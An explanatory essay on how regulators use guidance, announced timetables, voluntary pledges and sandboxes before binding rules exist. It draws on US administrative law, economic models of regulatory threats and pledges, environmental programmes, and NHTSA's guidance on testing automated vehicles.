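# Interim regulatory signals: guidance, announced timetables, voluntary commitments and sandboxes before formal rules

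## What an interim signal is, and how to judge one

An interim regulatory signal is a public act by which a government tells firms what it expects of them, or what it plans to require, before any binding rule on the matter exists. Governments often use these signals when a technology is new, because a regulator who writes a rule with little experience of the product may require the wrong thing and then find the requirement hard to remove. But if the regulator says nothing, firms have to guess what will be required. A company deciding today how to test a driverless taxi, for example, cannot know whether its tests will satisfy a rule issued in five years.

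Interim signals take four main forms. Guidance is an agency's published statement of what it recommends or how it reads the law, and is not binding in itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, has issued guidance suggesting what developers of automated driving systems should explain to the public about safety. In a scope-and-schedule announcement, an agency says what a coming rule will cover and when it is due but leaves the rule's final content open. US agencies do this twice a year in the Unified Agenda, a public list of the rules they are working on. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by firms, often brokered by government, with no legal penalty of its own for breach. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In a regulatory sandbox, chosen firms operate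 under supervision and under relaxed or tailored rules for a limited time. Britain's financial regulator runs one for new financial products. These forms often overlap, since a guidance document can include a timetable and a sandbox can rest on promises by the firms in it.

### How an American agency makes a binding rule

A formal rule is a legally binding requirement made by a legislature or an agency. An agency such as NHTSA must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. It must also follow its parent department's procedures, currently set out in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since 27 May 2026.

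The agency first submits a request to its department setting out the need for the rule, the legal authority for it and tentative target dates, and a departmental task force decides whether the work may go ahead. If the rule is likely to cost the economy $100 million or more a year, the agency normally has to give the public an extra round of comment. It can do this by describing the problem and asking for data in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, before any text exists, or by issuing a supplemental notice later. Next, the agency publishes the notice of proposed rulemaking, with the draft text, the evidence behind it and an analysis of costs and benefits. The public typically has 60 days to comment on a significant rule and at least 90 on one that would cost $500 million a year. The White House also reviews significant rules.

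In the final rule, the agency must respond to each significant issue that commenters raised. The rule has an effective date and often a later compliance date, because carmakers need time to redesign vehicles and retool factories. Opponents can still challenge the rule in court, and a judge may cancel it as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence.

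Most of these steps take weeks or months, but the preparation between them adds up to years. The department wants a rule's benefits to exceed its costs unless a statute or a compelling safety need dictates otherwise, and an agency that lacks the data to show this should commission studies. The agency must also identify ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each new significant rule. Opponents of the costliest rules can win a formal hearing on disputed facts, with cross-examination of witnesses. The demand for evidence is hardest to meet for new technology, because few products are in use and there are barely any accident records to justify a standard.

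The department's procedural rule took a little over a year to go from proposal to effect. The department proposed it on 16 May 2025, took comments for a month and received 18, most of them supportive. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves DOT Rulemaking Procedure Final Rule* (2026), a blog post, the text went to White House review on 24 February 2026 and came out a month later. This rule was much easier to complete than a contested safety standard would be, because the department expected no direct cost to industry and much of the text restored procedures that it had first codified in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2019) and repealed in 2021.

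Changing a rule means going through the rulemaking process again. This is one source of lock-in, in which a requirement becomes hard to change because firms, courts and agencies have adapted to it. Carmakers design parts and tests around the requirement, suppliers invest in making those parts, judges settle what its words mean, and all of them then have something to lose from a revision. Even an attempt to repeal a rule can fail. NHTSA repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in 1981, but two years later the Supreme Court held, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, that the agency had not given adequate reasons. The 2026 procedures partly address lock-in by favouring rules that set a level of performance over rules that prescribe a design. They also call for a review of most rules every ten years, which is longer than driverless taxis have carried paying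 passengers. The review covers, among other things, whether the rule keeps out a newer technology that would be as safe for less money, or safer.

### The legal standing of guidance

Guidance is exempt from most of this procedure because it is not binding. The 2026 procedures require the department to state this prominently in every guidance document and to avoid words like "shall" and "must" except when describing existing law. A firm does not break the law merely by ignoring guidance. A new administration can withdraw guidance without the long process required to repeal a rule, and anyone may petition for its withdrawal and expect a reply within 90 days.

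Firms often comply anyway. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, attributes this to fear of bad publicity and damage to the share price, and to the hope that good standing will bring less scrutiny later. In a survey the note cites, one company officer compared the relationship with the regulator to that of a child with parents who need only raise an eyebrow.

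The U.S. Department of Transportation accepts that guidance can lead firms to make costly changes to their conduct, so its 2026 procedures require a good-faith estimate of that cost. The procedures also slow down the most important guidance. A document that is likely to have an annual effect of $100 million on the economy, or that raises certain novel legal or policy issues, needs the Secretary's approval, White House review and, generally, at least 30 days of public comment. Guidance on a new technology will probably need these steps fairly often, so NHTSA can no longer count on issuing guidance quickly.

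Courts have also become more willing to review guidance. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows suits only against "final" agency action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court set two conditions for finality: the agency must have finished deciding, and its action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Guidance usually failed the second condition. In *Sackett* (2012) and *Hawkes* (2016), the Court let landowners sue over an agency's finding that the Clean Water Act covered their land, and in *Hawkes* it called for a "pragmatic" approach that considers the practical effect of an agency's statement.

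*The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* describes how appeals courts have since diverged on when they will review guidance. The D.C. Circuit still looks for a direct legal consequence. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, is likely to review guidance that firms can reasonably rely on in planning their conduct. In *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023) it applied this approach to a no-action letter, in which an agency's staff state that they will not recommend enforcement. The letter had allowed PredictIt, a small market for trading on election outcomes, to operate for research purposes under conditions that included a cap of 5,000 traders per contract, an arrangement very close to a sandbox for a single firm. When the agency withdrew the letter, PredictIt's affiliates sued, and the court held at a preliminary stage that the withdrawal was probably reviewable. *The New Frontier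 of Guidance Reviewability* argues that this went too far, because the letter bound only the staff who issued it. Even so, a regulator that ends a trial in the Fifth Circuit may now have to defend that decision in court.

A disclaimer gives the agency limited protection. In February 2025 the US Department of Education sent schools and universities a letter on race-conscious programmes, with a statement that it did not have the force of law. In *American Federation of Teachers v. Department of Education* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland did not accept that statement. The letter read like a command, schools risked losing federal money, and the department had cited the letter as the basis for investigating 51 colleges. The court concluded that the letter was in substance a binding rule, which the department had issued without notice and comment, and cancelled it.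 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the government dropped its appeal in January 2026.

Withdrawing guidance can also go wrong. From 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) let developers of clean energy projects qualify for certain tax credits by spending five percent of a project's cost before the deadline. In 2025 it ended that option for most wind and solar projects. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled the change as arbitrary and capricious in *Oregon Environmental Council v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026). According to *Court Vacates IRS Notice 2025-42* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, one of the main faults was that the IRS had not adequately dealt with the industry's reliance on the old test. The IRS can try again with better reasons, and an appeals court could still overturn the ruling. But the ruling suggests that guidance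 can also become locked in once firms have spent a decade planning around it.

### Guidance as a provisional rule

Critics see this as an agency making law while dodging the procedures for making law. Kessler and Sabel (2021), in *The Uncertain Future of Administrative Law*, argue that the informality serves a purpose under uncertainty, when nobody can put reliable odds on what will happen. Ordinary rulemaking works when experts can gather the relevant science and write it into a rule. When the science is changing, they argue, an agency does better with guidance, which they describe as a provisional rule "that invites its own revision". The agency announces what it currently counts as compliance. Firms can propose other methods, which the agency must consider fairly, and the agency explains why when it changes course. Each step should supply information for the next.

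This only works if information comes back. Kessler and Sabel point to arrangements such as compulsory reporting of product failures and side effects, which reveal hazards nobody foresaw at approval. They also take seriously two abuses that the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo has documented. Officials can bend guidance to please a favoured constituency, or apply it so rigidly that it in effect becomes law. As a safeguard, they propose that courts focus more on whether the agency considered objections and gave reasons for its choices than on whether it should have used a more demanding procedure.

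They call their essay exploratory, and it is better read as an account of how guidance could work than as evidence of how agencies usually work. An agency that publishes recommendations and collects nothing in return is acting informally but not learning from it.

### Four tests

The same four tests can be put to a carmakers' pledge, an AI timetable or a sandbox:

1. Did firms behave more safely than they would have done without the signal?
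2. Did the regulator learn something it could use?
3. Did a binding rule come sooner, later or not at all?
4. Could the regulator revise the signal cheaply?

A signal may do well on one test and badly on another. For example, an order to report crashes might not change the vehicles but still give the regulator the data it needs for a standard, provided the data are comparable across firms and concern something a rule could govern.

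A regulator may benefit from delaying a rule while it gathers more facts. But an interim signal can also remove the justification for a rule. Before proposing a rule, an agency under the U.S. Department of Transportation must consider whether reasonable alternatives make it unnecessary, and a voluntary pledge is an obvious alternative. The pledge also changes the cost-benefit analysis. If most firms already comply, a rule would prevent fewer crashes, although it would also cost less to impose.

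A signal that changes firms' behaviour can be harder to revise. Firms that take a signal seriously spend money acting on it, and the IRS case shows how that spending can later obstruct a change. An agency that words its guidance firmly enough to move reluctant firms also risks, as the Department of Education did, that a court will treat the document as an unlawful rule.

The test of safer behaviour is the hardest to apply because it depends on a baseline that nobody can observe, which is what firms would have done without the signal. Suppose 40 percent of new cars have automatic emergency braking (which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision) in the year their makers sign a pledge, and 90 percent have it five years later. With the same observed rise, the pledge could have added 5 points, if insurers, safety ratings and buyers would have brought the share to 85 percent anyway,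 or 35 points, if the share would have stalled at 55 percent.

A signal can look more effective than it was because governments tend to broker pledges when a technology is nearly ready, and because the firms that sign first had often already planned to comply. It can also look less effective than it was, because a firm that expects a signal may act before it arrives, which puts part of the effect in the "before" figures. To estimate the effect, an analyst can compare outcomes with a projection of the earlier trend, signers with firms that did not sign, or one country with another. These comparisons are all imperfect. For example, firms outside a pledge may copy those inside it. Where no comparison is credible, a rising adoption rate is weak evidence that the signal worked, and its effect remains unknown.

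Disclosure is also easy to count and easy to mistake for safety. A developer can publish a long description of its testing without changing any tests, so counting such documents measures how much developers publish, not how safe their products are. Crash counts can mislead in the other direction, since a company that records every minor collision will look worse than one that records few. Publication may still improve conduct if customers, insurers or journalists read the documents and penalize developers for what they find. Showing that it did would require evidence of a change in the product or its use, such as a redesigned component, a postponed launch or a lower injury rate per mile.

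## How a signal changes behaviour before a rule exists

An interim signal works by changing what firms expect, since it cannot compel anyone. A firm that learns more about a coming rule can invest in safety with less risk of having to redo the work. A firm that thinks a rule has become more likely may also invest in safety, but in the hope of preventing the rule. If it succeeds, the public can end up with some safety now but less later than the rule would have brought.

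### Waiting for the rule

Suppose a carmaker can develop a safety system for $100 million, and a rule on such systems will arrive in a year. The system will be worth $180 million to the company if the design satisfies the rule, but only $40 million if it doesn't and the company has to rework it. The company considers both outcomes equally likely, so on average the system is worth $110 million and investing now nets $10 million.

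The company can also wait for the rule and invest only if its design qualifies. That gives it an even chance of gaining $80 million in one year, which is worth $36.4 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent. Investing now would be profitable, but waiting is worth $26.4 million more, so the company waits. This difference is the option value of waiting, which is what a decision-maker gains by delaying a costly choice until more is known. Waiting spares the company an even chance of losing $60 million and costs it only $3.6 million, because any profit arrives later. The calculation leaves out people whom the system would have protected from injury during that year, because the company does not bear most of their losses.

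An agency can weaken the case for waiting before it finishes the rule. Suppose it announces that the rule will set a stopping distance and let manufacturers choose the sensors. A design that falls short would then need only adjustment, and might be worth $95 million. Investing now would net $37.5 million, more than the $36.4 million value of waiting, so the company goes ahead. The value of waiting is unchanged because a company that had waited still would not pay $100 million for a system worth $95 million.

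| What the company expects | Invest now ($ million) | Wait a year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 10 | 36.4 |
| A design that fails the rule is worth 80 | 30 | 36.4 |
| A design that fails the rule is worth 95 | 37.5 | 36.4 |
| A failed design is worth 40, but the odds of success are 75 percent | 45 | 54.5 |
| A failed design is worth 40, but the odds of success are 90 percent | 66 | 65.5 |

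Partial reassurance may therefore achieve nothing. In this example, the announcement has to raise the value of a failed design to about $93 million, or the odds of success to about 89 percent, before the company stops waiting. The company also has to believe the announcement. If it sees even a 5 percent chance that the agency will abandon the announced scope and leave a failed design worth only $40 million, it goes back to waiting. This conflicts with the aim of keeping signals easy to revise, because an agency that is visibly prepared to change course gives firms a reason to wait.

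A timetable without content can even work backwards. If a failed design is worth $80 million, investing now nets $30 million. That is better than waiting five years for the rule, which is worth $24.8 million, but worse than waiting one year. Announcing that the rule is close, while saying little about what it will require, can thus persuade a firm to hold off. (This assumes that the date does not change what the firm earns by investing now. A firm that could sell the system profitably for five years before any rule would have more reason to start.)

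Some uncertainty about a future rule is unavoidable. Montagnes and Wolton's *Rule versus Discretion* models a firm that must invest in a new market before anyone knows how much harm its product will do. Because safety rules are costly for firms, the right requirement depends on the size of the harm, so an honest regulator cannot promise the details early. If the rules cost firms nothing, the regulator would require the firm to prevent all the harm, and the firm would know what to expect.

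### Acting to avoid the rule

Firms also respond to the background threat, which is the chance, as they see it, that a binding rule or enforcement follows if they do not act. Call this chance p0, and call the chance that remains after a voluntary commitment p1. If the mandate would cost a firm M, the firm will accept a commitment that costs v as long as

v ≤ (p0 − p1)M.

A carmaker might face a mandate that would cost it $200 million. It puts the probability of the mandate at 60 percent without a pledge and 25 percent with one, so the pledge is worth up to 35 percent of $200 million, or $70 million. If the pledge costs $50 million, the carmaker signs, because its expected spending falls from $120 million to $100 million ($50 million for the pledge plus 25 percent of $200 million).

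The same formula applies when a firm makes a pledge to avert a rule. A firm that responds only to the threat of the rule signs when the pledge lowers its expected spending on safety. The carmaker's $20 million saving is exactly the fall in that spending. The public can still be better off if the firm spends the money sooner or gets more safety per dollar than it would have under the mandate. But a regulator cannot infer from an expensive pledge that safety has improved overall.

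A strong threat is also not enough by itself. If a pledge reduces the probability of a mandate only from 90 to 85 percent, it is worth $10 million to the carmaker. A regulator who convinces firms that a rule is coming whatever they do encourages them to prepare for it but removes their reason to offer an alternative.

Economists developed this logic mainly for pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator and a polluter who bargain while legislation remains possible. With a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, and the firm generally cuts pollution more when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement can reach the socially best level of pollution control, but it may also fall short.

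Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why the public might settle for less than a rule would give it. In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organize and lobby for a mandate, which takes time and money. Firms can cut just enough that consumers choose not to lobby. Under certain assumptions about how lobbying works, both sides end up better off than if they had fought over a mandate, because neither spends resources on lobbying. However, lobbying already tends to produce rules that are too weak, because consumers are numerous and each is tempted to leave the work to others. A voluntary cut that both sides prefer to a fight can be even further from the socially best level.

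The relation between threat and voluntary effort is less regular than the formula suggests, because the cut needed to head off a rule also rises with the rule's probability. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show this with a model in which an environmental group must pay to campaign for a rule. Suppose the rule would require 50 units of pollution cuts, and the campaign costs the group as much as 5 units of cuts are worth to it. Under their equations, if the campaign has a 15 percent chance of success, the industry cuts about 17 units, which is enough to keep the group from campaigning. At 50 percent, preventing the campaign would take a cut of 40 units, and the industry prefers to do nothing and risk the rule. At 90 percent, the industry cuts about 44 units, since it would otherwise almost certainly have to cut 50. Moderate threats can therefore produce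 less voluntary action than weak ones. Lyon and Maxwell offer their analysis as an explanation for voluntary climate measures in the early 2000s, when 28 large companies promised emission cuts although the US government rejected mandatory ones.

A pledge that would benefit a group of firms may not be worth signing for any one of them. Suppose ten carmakers each face the $200 million mandate, and each signature on the pledge contributes equally to the fall from 60 to 25 percent. One signature lowers the probability by 3.5 points, which is worth $7 million to the firm that signs but costs it $50 million. No carmaker would sign on these terms, although each would gain $20 million if all ten did. The government can change this by agreeing to hold off only if everyone joins, which makes each signature decisive. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) finds that when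 an industry-wide target is backed by the threat of an emissions tax, some firms still have an incentive to take part while others free ride.

These models can make voluntary pledges look more lasting than they are. Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms cannot undo their voluntary cuts, for instance because they have built them into their factories, as do Lyon and Maxwell. A promise to test products in a certain way is easier to undo than a redesigned braking system, and a firm that made the promise to avoid a rule has less reason to keep it once a rule is no longer likely.

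### When a commitment postpones a rule

Suppose a voluntary commitment would provide 40 units of safety a year from year 2, and a rule would provide 100 units a year from year 5. (A unit might be ten serious injuries prevented.) If the rule still arrives on time, the public gains 120 units from the commitment in years 2, 3 and 4. But each year that the commitment postpones the rule leaves the public with 40 units instead of 100, a loss of 60. A two-year delay therefore cancels that gain, and a three-year delay leaves the public 60 units worse off than with no commitment.

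Discounting makes the commitment look somewhat better because its benefits come first. At 10 percent a year, the break-even point moves from two years to about 2.6. Assuming that firms would have provided 20 of the 40 units anyway has a larger effect in the other direction. The commitment then adds only 60 units before year 5, and a one-year postponement cancels that gain.

A regulator may also use the extra time to learn. If a year's delay raises the rule's benefit from 100 units a year to 110, the improvement makes up for the 60 lost units after six years. This is the best argument for postponement, but it holds only if the commitment supplies information that the regulator lacks and would use. Applying any of this reasoning to a real case, such as the carmakers' pledge on automatic emergency braking, also requires estimating when the rule would otherwise have come.

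### The argument over agency threats

Agencies sometimes make explicit threats in speeches, warning letters or private meetings. Most legal writers regard this as a way around proper procedure, but Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends it for industries that are changing quickly. Wu argues that an agency that makes a rule on poor facts may be stuck with it for a long time, while one that stays out lets the industry's business models form without public input. An agency can make a threat quickly and can usually withdraw it. Wu considers the practice much harder to justify in a settled industry, where the facts are clearer.

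Wu's leading example is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users, including the freedom to use applications of their choice. The FCC had no rule requiring this. It then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company settled in less than a month, paying $15,000 and admitting nothing.

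Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, sees this as closer to a protection racket than to regulation. Brito first objects that Wu offers a false choice, because an agency short of facts can hold workshops or issue a notice of inquiry, as the FCC did on the same subject three years after Powell's speech. In response to Wu's point about uncertainty, Brito argues that officials who know too little to write a good rule also know too little to make a good threat. Wu would then have to argue that mistaken threats do less harm than mistaken rules, but a mistaken threat does real harm if it changes behaviour, and officials who think threats do little harm will make more of them.

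This objection is strongest against threats that favour a particular design. A regulator can know that a product is injuring people without knowing the best remedy, and demanding that the firm fix the problem requires less foresight than setting a technical standard. Brito's own case study of Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, powerful magnets, illustrates this. Brito says threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission drove the manufacturer out of business, but admits that this is a single anecdote. Children had suffered intestinal blockages after swallowing the magnets. The case supports the complaint about procedure much more than the idea that the commission should have waited.

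Brito is more convincing on legal authority. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the FCC lacked jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service under the Communications Act, and cancelled an order enforcing principles based largely on Powell's. Wu says that agencies should not use threats to avoid explicit limits set by Congress, but the FCC example is hard to reconcile with that advice, and nobody would enforce the advice. A small company under investigation may find it cheaper to settle than to find out whether the agency had any power over it.

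Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, criticizes Wu. When computers began to appear in medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration relied on informal statements of the kind Wu recommends. The statements became outdated as computing changed, and left weak default rules in place for decades. Cortez thinks the FCC did better because it soon turned its threats into binding rules. On this view, a threat should soon lead to a rule, and an uncertain agency can experiment with the timing of a rule instead of doing without one. This is a serious problem for Wu because the main attraction of a threat is that the agency can revise it easily, and an agency that feels no pressure to act may never do so.

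Legislators make threats as well. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) examines ten cases in which lawmakers held back legislation on the understanding that firms, universities or other bodies would change their conduct. The threat has to be credible, because passing a law takes effort and firms may suspect that the legislator is bluffing. Halfteck identifies several things that can make it credible, including a prior public commitment, a reputation for following through, and plain anger. In the formula, these all raise p0. An implied promise to drop the bill if firms comply lowers p1, and it has to be credible too. Halfteck accepts that threats can control behaviour well in the short term, but concludes that their long-run damage to democratic procedure outweighs this benefit. The article instead proposes a law focused on outcomes or risks, with delayed effect and an expiry date.

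Part of that damage comes from secrecy. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, studied pressure on internet companies using the court record of *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over US officials' contacts with social media platforms. Of the 92 events from 2021 described in the court's decision, 67 were emails, calls or meetings, and 23 were public statements such as speeches and press conferences. The record shows exchanges that outsiders normally don't see, but these proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the record is disputed, was assembled by people looking for improper pressure, and was found inadequate by the Supreme Court.

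American courts allow officials to persuade firms but not to coerce them. Álvarez Ugarte argues that this distinction is hard to apply, since an official with power over a firm can put pressure on it without mentioning that power. In the 1970s the chairman of the FCC offered broadcasters "some thoughts" about evening programmes for families, and they quickly adopted a new policy. Firms seldom sue over such pressure, and the people affected may not know that it took place. Álvarez Ugarte therefore proposes that officials and companies record their contacts and disclose them regularly.

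The proposal would also be useful for safety pledges. Outsiders can read what the firms promised, but they usually cannot see what the regulator offered in return. Unless they know whether officials agreed to hold back a rule, and for how long, they cannot tell whether the bargain was a good one.

### Evidence from environmental programmes

Pollution is easier to study than most safety problems because US factories have had to report their releases of many toxic chemicals since 1987. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 Program, which asked firms to cut releases of 17 of these chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Firms that joined received favourable publicity and some technical help, and those that stayed out or missed the targets faced no penalty. Innes and Sam (2008) note that the EPA called participation "enforcement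 neutral", meaning that joining would bring no relief from ordinary enforcement and refusing would bring no extra scrutiny.

The threat behind the programme was therefore weak, at least for any single firm. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may turn to such programmes when political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible. If so, firms have little left to fear and will probably do little beyond what they had already planned.

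According to Maxwell and colleagues, releases of the 17 chemicals in the 33/50 programme fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, against 22 percent for the other reported chemicals. The programme did not necessarily cause this 20-point gap, because the EPA did not pick the chemicals at random and they may have been easier to replace. A firm that switched from a listed chemical to an unlisted one would also have widened the gap without reducing pollution as much as the figures suggest. Because the targets used 1988 as their starting point, firms could also count cuts they had made before the programme existed.

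Comparing firms that joined with firms that did not introduces a different bias, because firms that would have cut their releases more anyway are more likely to join. Suppose that, without the programme, participants would have cut their releases by 35 percent and other firms by 20 percent. If participants then cut theirs by 45 percent, the gap between the groups is 25 percentage points, but the programme accounts for only 10 of them. Adjusting for size and industry removes some of the bias, but leaves differences that researchers cannot easily measure, such as a manager's existing plan to replace a solvent. A more convincing study would need something that led some firms to join but was otherwise unrelated to their emissions, such as random invitations.

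Maxwell and colleagues studied the threat of regulation itself, which avoids the question of who joined. They compared US states' releases of the 17 chemicals from 1987 to 1992, per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. They measured the threat by membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per head of population. Since pollution might itself affect membership, they predicted membership from other features of each state, including education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had significantly lower releases per dollar. This fits the theory, but education and voting may also be associated with cleaner industries or choosier customers, which could explain some or all of the difference.

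The clearest measurement comes from coal-fired power plants. US law had long required old plants to meet modern emission limits if their owners substantially modified them, but the EPA had rarely enforced this. In 1998 the agency signalled that it would become stricter, and in 1999 and 2000 it took action over 46 plants. In *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007) estimated the risk of a lawsuit over each plant from its history of emissions and investment. They then tracked monthly emissions at the oldest and dirtiest plants, controlling for fixed differences between plants and for changes that affected all plants in a given month. Plants whose lawsuit risk was one standard deviation higher had cut their emissions by about 10 percent more just before the lawsuits.

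This is good evidence that firms react to a threat before anyone carries it out, though the conditions were unusually favourable. The law already existed, and an owner who lost in court could face fines of up to $25,000 a day and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in new equipment costs. The threat also applied to individual plants. Keohane and colleagues found that a plant's current emissions helped predict whether the EPA would sue over it, so an owner who cut emissions lowered the risk to that plant whatever its competitors did. A firm deciding whether to join an industry-wide pledge has much less influence over the risk it faces.

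## Voluntary guidance and safety self-assessments for automated vehicles, 2013 to 2020

NHTSA relied on guidance to influence the testing of automated driving systems (ADS) before anyone was hurt. These systems do the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. No federal safety standard covered them when companies began testing, so NHTSA had no requirement to enforce comparable to the emissions law that let the EPA threaten power-plant owners. The agency also has no power to approve a vehicle before it goes on the road. US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and an ordinary car with a self-driving computer added can meet all of them. NHTSA could order a recall if a system turned out to be dangerous.

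### From advice to the states to a signed letter

NHTSA advised state governments before it advised companies. In its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, issued on 30 May 2013, it strongly recommended that states allow self-driving vehicles on public roads only for testing. Laurenza explained in *NHTSA's Drive For Automated Vehicle Safety* that the statement's main purpose was to caution state governments. In its *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (2016), NHTSA promised to propose best practices for industry within six months.

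It published them that September in NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). The agency said it had chosen guidance over a rule to deliver a first framework sooner. It mainly asked developers for a Safety Assessment, a letter reporting on 15 areas of their systems. These included the "operational design domain" (the roads, speeds and weather in which the system is supposed to work), how the vehicle detects and responds to objects, and the "fallback" (how it reaches a safe state when something fails).

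For each area, a named company official would sign one of three statements: the system met the guidance, it did not, or the area did not apply. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a new feature went onto public roads. It also wanted a new letter after any significant update, such as software that let the vehicle drive faster or in new places. The agency might also ask for more detail.

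The request for letters could not take effect at once because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get White House approval before it collects information from the public, even if answering is voluntary. But NHTSA listed a rule making the letter mandatory among its next steps, and said it would consider requiring developers to register. The 2016 policy thus partly announced a coming rule, and a company that prepared the paperwork early could expect to need it later.

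### What NHTSA dropped in 2017

A year later, under a new administration, NHTSA replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which renamed the letter a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment and changed nearly everything about it.

| | September 2016 | September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 15 | 12 (without privacy, ethical considerations, or registration and certification) |
| Addressed to | NHTSA | The public, particularly states and consumers |
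| Timing | At least four months before road testing | Encouraged before testing, but no need to delay |
| Updates | A new letter after each significant change | Left to the company |
| Possible answers on each topic | Meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable | Considered during development, or not applicable |
| Systems that a driver must supervise | Covered | Not covered |
| Prospect of a duty to file | NHTSA planned a rule | No duty, no means of compelling anyone, no federal approval |

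The cut from 15 topics to 12 probably mattered least. Most of the engineering topics remained, though "data recording and sharing" became just "data recording". The change in the possible answers weakened the assessments more. A statement that a system meets the guidance can be wrong, and a company official had to sign it, whereas it is very hard to show that a company did not "consider" crashworthiness. A developer that considered a safeguard and rejected it could truthfully give the same answer as one that adopted it.

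Much of the 2016 version, however, was general. For instance, it asked developers to follow a "robust design and validation process", and two engineers could easily disagree about whether a company had done so. Neither version included a pass/fail test for vehicles. Nor did NHTSA's 2017 *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, which used a fictitious vehicle to illustrate one of the 12 topics, crashworthiness. The template asked for a summary of crash simulations and of the company's benchmarks, but did not suggest what the benchmarks should be.

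NHTSA defended this flexibility by saying that the technology was changing fast and that no single standard existed for judging a developer's methods. It wanted the self-assessments to show that companies were thinking about safety and talking to the department, to encourage the industry to set its own norms, and to build public trust. These are reasonable aims for a regulator worried about locking in the wrong requirement. However, only the industry norms directly affect how safe a vehicle is, and a company can build trust without giving the regulator information it could use to write a rule.

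The department issued two more documents in this series. The October 2018 version, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, mostly extended the guidance to other branches of the department, such as those responsible for trucks and transit, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules. That version suggested that states consider requirements for test drivers but gave no specific examples. The fourth version followed in 2020, along with a voluntary scheme for publishing information about road tests. FreightWaves reported in *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* that neither mentioned tightening safety standards.

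### How the federal advice changed California's rules

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, traffic and insurance. An automated vehicle does not fit this division well, because the vehicle is also the driver. In 2016 and 2017, NHTSA urged the states to leave regulation of automated vehicles' performance to the federal government, arguing that differing state laws would slow a technology that could save lives.

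NHTSA's 2016 advice to states was contradictory. It told them not to turn its guidance into legal requirements, but its model state policy recommended that a developer apply for permission to test, certify in the application that it followed the same guidance, and show that it could pay at least $5 million in damages. In 2017 NHTSA resolved the contradiction by weakening the model policy, which still described an application process but only as something states might consider. The agency also "strongly" encouraged states not to write the guidance into law for any phase of development, testing or deployment.

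In draft regulations dated 30 September 2016, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2016) proposed that developers certify that their testing followed the 2016 federal guidance. The next draft would have made a voluntary federal document compulsory in the state where many developers tested. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) explains that a company would have to submit a copy of its 15-point federal letter if it wanted to test without a driver or offer automated vehicles to the public.

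The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed this in *California’s Proposed Autonomous Vehicle Rules Could Be Improved*. It argued that a state should not force companies to comply with guidance that the federal government had declared non-binding, and pointed out that NHTSA had asked states not to do so. The objection is sound as a matter of procedure, since NHTSA had invited public comments on its policy but had not put the 15 points through a rulemaking. However, a state can run its own rulemaking on what it wants from applicants, and California was doing so.

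The argument became moot in October 2017, when the California DMV (2018) deleted the requirement, a month after NHTSA replaced its policy. A developer would have to submit a safety assessment only if it had already published one. StateScoop's *California publishes revised autonomous vehicle regulations, highlights federal authority* reported that Brian Soublet, the department's chief counsel, emphasized that the state was following NHTSA's lead. California kept its permit system and its other conditions. Still, the federal guidance led the state to drop a binding requirement before it took force, and its influence is unusually easy to trace here.

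### Who filed

| Date | Companies that had filed | Available comparison |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 3 | 55 companies with permits to test in California |
| Late 2019 | 16 | 62 California permits (count from January 2019) |
| 2020 | 23 | 66 companies with California permits |
| October 2024 | 27 | 59 companies that NHTSA identified |
| August 2026 | 26 listed, after NHTSA removed nine dead links | None |

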